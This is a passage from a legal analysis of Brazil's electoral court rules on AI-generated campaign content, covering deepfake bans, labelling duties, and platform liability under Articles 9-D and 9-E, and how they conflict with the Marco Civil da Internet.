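- Electoral courts may sign agreements with universities and other bodies that have experts in digital forensics and AI.

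- Companies that offer AI systems may not let them rank or recommend candidates, even if a user asks, or create sexual images of candidates.

The provisions on proof address the problem in Minas Gerais, although an innocent defendant may find it just as hard to prove that a recording is genuine. The chatbot restriction greatly extends the 2024 rule, which covered only the campaigns' own bots.

The court did not change Article 9-C, but the new blackout made its meaning less clear. If Article 9-C §1 prohibits every synthetic voice that favours or harms a candidate, a campaign would rarely have a lawful, labelled one to withhold in the last three days. The blackout makes more sense if the court assumed that some were lawful. In *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, Coura, Liz and Gomes argue that this division between labelled AI and banned deepfakes treats similar content inconsistently,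 because generative AI can now produce from scratch what once required altering an existing video.

At first the TSE applied the deepfake ban strictly. Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024, had posted a TikTok video in which foreign public figures appeared to support him. The TSE described the ban as "objective" and held that a fine applied, which suggests that the manipulation itself was enough. On 8 May 2026 the full court unanimously rejected his appeal (TSE, 2026).

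A much more prominent case followed within three months. On 25 July, the Partido Liberal showed an AI-generated version of former president Jair Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest, at its national convention (Correio Braziliense, 2026). The convention made his son Flávio the party's presidential candidate. Correio Braziliense's *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (2026) reported that the video set Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court against Nunes Marques, by then president of the TSE, over the limits on AI. In mid-August, Fuzeira's *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes* (2026) reported that the TSE's judges disagreed about the scope of the ban and had doubts about the penalties.

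In early September, the TSE adopted a narrower reading of the deepfake ban. AI content is now a prohibited deepfake only if it is election propaganda, is realistic enough to pass for a real recording, and is meant to alter a person's image or voice (Meio News, *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular*, 2026). Most of the judges followed the rapporteur, Nunes Marques (Correio do Povo, *TSE define três critérios para definir o que é deepfake ilícito*).

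The realism condition is close to what two contributors proposed in January 2024, when they asked the court to ban only fakes meant to make people believe that the person shown was real. Cármen Lúcia rejected both proposals, so campaigns and regional judges did not have such a test for the 2024 elections. The court's ruling introduced one about two weeks into the 2026 campaign. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that the ruling could affect more than 50 cases, including simulated endorsements and invented opinion polls.

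## How the platform duties were written, and the vote of 27 February

Campaigns have to obey the labelling rule and the deepfake ban, but voters mostly see campaign material on social networks, search engines and messaging apps. The court's main decision about these platforms was whether they would have to act only after a judge had found content unlawful, or as soon as a user complained or they found the content themselves. The public draft left this unclear. Many contributors asked that platforms be required to act only after a court order, but the court refused.

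### Court order or user complaint

In 2024, the general rule was Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, which usually made a platform liable for harm caused by a user's post only if it had disobeyed a specific court order to remove the post. The aim was to protect free expression, since a platform that risks damages for posts it leaves up but not for posts it deletes will probably delete too much. Article 57-B §4 of the elections law applies the same principle to boosted content. That provision was the greater obstacle for the TSE, because the court's rules may only carry out that law.

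If a platform waits for a judge, a fake posted the night before the vote can cause harm before anyone rules on it. A platform can act within minutes without waiting, but its staff then have to decide whether a claim about a small-town mayor is false.

The draft told platforms to investigate and remove unlawful boosted content "after notification". Thirteen entries in the TSE's table of contributions would have tied this duty to the courts:

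| Proposed trigger | Entries | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A court order, judicial decision or judicial notice | 8 | 0 |
| Notice from the electoral courts, or notice "of a decision" | 2 | 0 |
| Notice under Article 57-B §4 of the elections law, or Article 28 §4 of the resolution, which repeats its rule | 3 | 0 |

Some entries are nearly identical, so there are fewer than thirteen separate arguments. Cármen Lúcia also rejected a broader proposal that included judicial notice and one that required formal notice from a "competent authority". The three entries in the last row are the hardest to dismiss, because they would have had the court apply a rule that Congress had already made.

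She accepted suggestions that expanded the platforms' duties. One required the platform to remove content before investigating it, instead of after. Another dropped the word "boosted", which extended the duty to posts that nobody had paid to promote. A third would have required the removal, without a request, of synthetic content that refers negatively to the electoral courts. The final text omits this clause, which would have covered even an obvious cartoon about a judge.

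Contributors also proposed time limits of two hours and 24 hours. Cármen Lúcia rejected most of these, but partly accepted a 24-hour procedure in which the platform would investigate, remove the content if it was unlawful, inform the user and keep records. The final text keeps the internal investigation but drops the deadline and the notice to the user, so these clauses give users no right to learn why a lawful post was removed.

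### The duty of care in Article 9-D

Article 9-D of the TSE's final text applies to any platform that allows political or electoral content. It must adopt and publicise measures to prevent or reduce the spread of facts that are notoriously untrue or gravely out of context and could harm the integrity of the electoral process. These include:

- terms of use and content policies that serve this aim

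- effective channels for notices and complaints

- corrective and preventive action, including better recommendation systems, with public results

- an assessment, in each election year, of the service's impact on electoral integrity, including gender-based political violence, and steps to reduce the risks

- improvements in the platform's technical and operational capacity

When a platform detects such content or a user reports it, the platform must immediately stop boosting it, monetising it and making it available, and must investigate the accounts involved. Under Article 9-D §4, these duties arise from the platform's social function and duty of care, and do not depend on notice from a judge. If the platform had boosted the falsehood, a court can also make it boost a correction, free of charge and with the same reach.

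The consultation improved the article in one respect, by replacing the draft's undefined "unlawful content" with false or gravely distorted facts through several partly accepted suggestions. But Cármen Lúcia rejected proposals to limit the duty to "manifestly" unlawful content, to reasonable and proportionate measures, or to a platform's best efforts. She partly accepted another suggestion, which would have based preventive action on each platform's "technological and operational capacities". The contributor had offered that phrase as a limit, but the final text uses it to impose a further duty, requiring platforms to improve those capacities.

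IDP's *Integridade da Informação nas Eleições e Plataformas Digitais* (2026) describes the logic of Article 9-D as preventive. Prevention is a reasonable approach to falsehoods that thousands of accounts repeat, but the court left out much of what would make the article enforceable. It doesn't specify who receives the impact assessment or by what date, and it sets no penalty for failing to produce one. It also has no size threshold, so a local discussion forum has the same duties as YouTube. Congress's stalled platform bill, No. 2630/2020, was expected to cover only services with at least 10 million users, according to Medeiros's *Urgência no ataque à mentira* (2023).

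The article also may not cover every deepfake. A false video about voting machines clearly falls within it, but a faked confession by a candidate for councillor may not, unless it threatens the integrity of the electoral process as well as the candidate's chances.

### Article 9-E and its origin

Article 9-E makes platforms jointly liable, in civil and administrative law, if they do not immediately take down certain content and accounts during the electoral period. It covers five "cases of risk":

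- anti-democratic acts that breach listed articles of the Penal Code

- notoriously untrue or gravely distorted facts that affect the integrity of the electoral process

- serious and immediate threats of violence against election judges, prosecutors and staff, or against court buildings, in order to obstruct constitutional powers or overthrow democracy

- hate speech, including racism, homophobia, and Nazi or fascist ideology

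- content made or manipulated with digital technology, AI included, that breaches the resolution's labelling rules

Article 9-E does not define "immediately". If the period starts when a user posts, a platform could be liable for content it had no way of knowing about. It makes more sense for the period to start when the platform detects the content or receives a complaint, as in Article 9-D, but Article 9-E does not specify this. It also sets no administrative penalty, and Article 105 prevents the TSE from creating one.

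The last item on the list is the hardest to apply. A platform can't always tell whether a campaign used AI, or whether an image is a customary montage that needs no label. Cármen Lúcia had rejected a suggestion that social networks identify manipulated posts, yet Article 9-E makes them liable for failing to remove unlabelled ones. A platform that leaves up an accurate but unlabelled AI picture of a planned clinic faces the same kind of liability as one that leaves up a threat to kill a judge. The safest response is therefore to remove anything doubtful.

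Article 9-E was almost certainly not in the public draft. The part of the TSE's table that covers Articles 9 to 10 has no entry for it, although it lists other provisions that had no counterpart in the draft. Cármen Lúcia also rejected suggestions to add sanctions to the platforms' general duty, or to hold them responsible for falsehoods listed in a TSE database. Under Article 9-G §5 of the final text, judges must follow the TSE's database of removal decisions to comply with Article 9-E, but the duty to consult that database is in Article 9-F. Most likely, someone inserted Article 9-E late, which moved the later articles down by one, and nobody corrected the reference.

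The wording of the first four items comes from an order that Alexandre de Moraes, then president of the TSE, issued on 2 May 2023 in his other role as a Supreme Court (STF) justice. The order, in the STF's *Inquérito 4.781 Distrito Federal* (2023), required four companies to explain what they did about seven kinds of content. The first four appear almost word for word in Article 9-E, but it covers threats against people in the election system rather than public servants in general, and it adds religion to the grounds for hate speech. Article 9-E omits the order's items on terrorism, crimes against children and violence against women, and adds an item on AI.

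The two texts also share an apparent mistake. Both cite the "sole paragraph" of Article 296 of the Penal Code, which deals with forging public seals and has no sole paragraph. The drafters almost certainly meant Article 286, whose sole paragraph covers inciting the armed forces against the constitutional powers. The shared mistake is strong evidence of copying, either from the order or from an earlier text that both used.

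This doesn't establish who proposed the article. In the vote the TSE published, Cármen Lúcia does not name the judges whose suggestions she partly accepted. Moraes may have proposed Article 9-E, or she or her staff may have borrowed from a public order he had signed.

### Moraes and the platforms

Moraes had been pressing the companies for more than a year. When the TSE adopted its disinformation resolution in October 2022, he said complaints of disinformation sent to platforms had risen by 1,671% since the 2020 election, according to Peduzzi (2022). On 1 March 2023, after the attack on the seats of government that January, he met Google, YouTube, Twitter, Facebook, Kwai, TikTok, Twitch and Telegram at the TSE. A working group on self-regulation and legislation followed, and the companies attended five more meetings by 4 April, according to the STF order.

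That month he told the heads of the regional electoral courts that platforms should fight Nazi, homophobic and anti-democratic posts as vigorously as they fight child pornography and copyright infringement (Itabira Online). On 25 April he gave the leaders of both houses of Congress proposals for the platform bill. Medeiros reported that the proposals would make platforms liable if they didn't immediately remove election falsehoods and hate speech, and would fine them R$100,000 for content they left up. Google and Meta wanted more debate on the bill, and a TikTok executive asked deputies to reject the urgent procedure for it.

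Google had campaigned against the bill on its blog, in advertisements and on its search page. In his order of 2 May, Moraes gave Google, Meta, Spotify and the video producer Brasil Paralelo one hour to remove the material, with a fine of R$150,000 per advertisement for each hour of delay. He wrote that lobbying was legitimate but that these methods might amount to abuse of economic power.

On 1 February 2024, a week after the hearing on election propaganda, Moraes argued at the opening of the electoral courts' year that platforms profit from disinformation and should answer for content that their algorithms promote (Congresso em Foco, 2024). He called for penalties for platforms that keep inauthentic accounts, refuse to remove hateful and anti-democratic content immediately, or fail to warn users about AI. Much of that list reappears in Article 9-E. He also asked Congress for a general law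 and said that the TSE would regulate the subject for the October elections.

### The session of 27 February

Cármen Lúcia presented all the election rules in a single session. Her slides for the session, the TSE's *Principais pontos das resoluções das Eleições 2024* (2024), begin with a calendar of 299 election events and also cover matters such as free public transport on polling day. In her written vote on propaganda, she called the platforms' obligations indispensable for their services to respect a duty of care and a social function that, in her view, the Constitution sets for everyone. She did not mention Article 19 of the Marco Civil or Article 57-B §4 of the elections law in the vote, so she did not directly answer the contributors who had relied on the court-order rule.

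The TSE's minutes record the outcome but not the debate. The seven judges were Moraes, Cármen Lúcia, Nunes Marques, Raul Araújo, Isabel Gallotti, Floriano de Azevedo Marques and André Ramos Tavares. They approved the text by majority, with Azevedo Marques dissenting only on Article 28 §7-B II. No judge voted against Article 9-E.

The disputed provision bans campaigns from paying a search engine to show their material when someone searches for a rival's name or nickname. It applies even if the advertisement is positive and mentions only the buyer. The minutes don't give his reasons. The argument for the ban is that a voter searching for one candidate shouldn't find another at the top of the page because the other paid. The argument against it is that separate clauses already prohibit negative and false search advertising, so this one mainly stops truthful advertising to voters who are comparing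 candidates. One contributor had proposed a public record of who bought which names, and Cármen Lúcia marked that suggestion "accept" as well.

The resolution took effect when it was published on 4 March, a day before the deadline. Platforms that already sold boosting then had 60 days to build the advertising archive.

### The archive and Google's withdrawal

Three nearly identical suggestions, all accepted, were to replace the draft's vague "transparency tools" with a searchable archive that the public could follow in real time. Article 27-A now requires platforms to keep such an archive, showing each political advertisement, its cost, who paid for it and the population groups in its audience. Researchers must be able to collect the data automatically. The duty applies every year, and a platform that doesn't comply can't obtain the TSE's accreditation to sell election advertising.

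The duty to keep an advertisement archive is the most concrete of the platform duties, because anyone can check whether an archive exists and works. Its broad scope is the difficulty. Political content includes anything about elections, parties, elected officials, candidates, government proposals, bills or political rights, however the platform classifies it. A charity's advertisement about a health bill would count, even in a year without elections, and so would Google's advertisements against the platform bill. The study that Moraes quoted in his STF order criticised Google for publishing data only on advertisements from candidates and parties, a gap that Article 27-A closes.

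In April 2024 Google announced that it would stop accepting political advertisements in Brazil from May, citing the TSE's new rules. The 60 days ended on 3 May. To stay in the market, Google would have had to identify political advertisements under the court's broad definition in a year of nationwide municipal elections. Its withdrawal meant that voters got no archive of new political advertising on Google. The clause that had divided the judges also lost much of its practical importance, because campaigns could no longer buy advertisements on the main search engine. A narrower definition, limited at first to candidates, parties and elections, might have kept Google in the market, but this was never tested.

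The withdrawal also made another clause more restrictive. Under Article 28 §1-A, platforms must exclude the official accounts of candidates and parties from their recommendations, and may promote those accounts' posts only through lawful paid boosting. Once Google stopped selling that boosting, a little-known candidate on YouTube had neither recommendations nor paid promotion to reach new voters. Platforms could still recommend supporters' personal accounts.

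### The conflict with Article 19

Critics objected that Article 9-E imposed the liability that Article 19 of the Marco Civil ruled out. Besides the challenge or revocation described earlier, the Instituto Sivis study *Protegendo o oásis enquanto aprendemos a usá-lo* recommended monitoring how judges applied the new provisions and providing legal support for local journalists convicted under them.

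Defenders had three main replies. The first was that Article 19 limits liability for damages and does not stop a regulator from requiring complaints channels or risk assessments. This is true of most of Article 9-D but not of Article 9-E, which expressly creates civil liability. The second was that Article 19 allows for legal provisions to the contrary, but a court resolution is a weak basis for such an exception when the elections law itself requires a court order for boosted content. The third relied on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision to uphold the TSE's earlier disinformation resolution. Under that resolution, however, platforms removed content on the court's orders, whereas Article 9-E requires them to judge the content themselves.

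On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court held Article 19 partly unconstitutional, by eight votes to three. Until Congress legislates, a platform can be liable for most unlawful content if it fails to act after a user's notice. Liability for offences against honour, such as defamation, still requires a court order. For paid advertisements and artificial distribution networks, the court presumes that the platform is liable. The court's thesis also makes an exception where the platform, after careful analysis, shows reasonable doubt that the content is unlawful. It records that Nunes Marques, who had voted for Article 9-E at the TSE, was outvoted on joint liability.

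The ruling removed much of the objection based on the Marco Civil, but it didn't test Article 9-E, because it expressly left election law and the TSE's own rules in place. The Supreme Court also limited liability for serious content more carefully than Article 9-E does. For categories such as anti-democratic acts and discrimination, it requires platforms to act without notice, but makes them liable under that duty only for a systemic failure, not for missing a single post. Article 9-E has no such limit and no exception for reasonable doubt, although both would have reduced the incentive to delete lawful posts.

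### The platform clauses in 2026

According to the TSE, the 2026 revision also requires platforms to remove, on their own initiative or on a judge's order, AI content that breaches the new blackout around polling day. The TSE's *Instrução nº 0600751-65.2019.6.00.0000* adds a paragraph to Article 9-D on what judges must specify when they order the suspension of a profile.

The revision did not settle platform liability, which ARTIGO 19 listed among the problems in the new text. The free-expression group, named after Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and not of the Marco Civil, questioned whether the resolution was internally consistent and how it fitted with the Supreme Court's ruling. It also had reservations about removing accounts of non-existent people and accounts that could unbalance the contest.

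IRIS's *Contribuições à Resolução do TSE sobre propaganda eleitoral* (2026) had proposed a role for local election judges in enforcing Article 9-E. These judges have supervisory powers they can use without waiting for a lawsuit, but Article 7 of the resolution restricts the use of those powers against the content of online propaganda. IRIS wanted to lift that restriction where a platform had failed systemically or breached its duty of care. The judge could then order immediate removal and open a case on the platform's liability, in which the company would have the right to defend itself.
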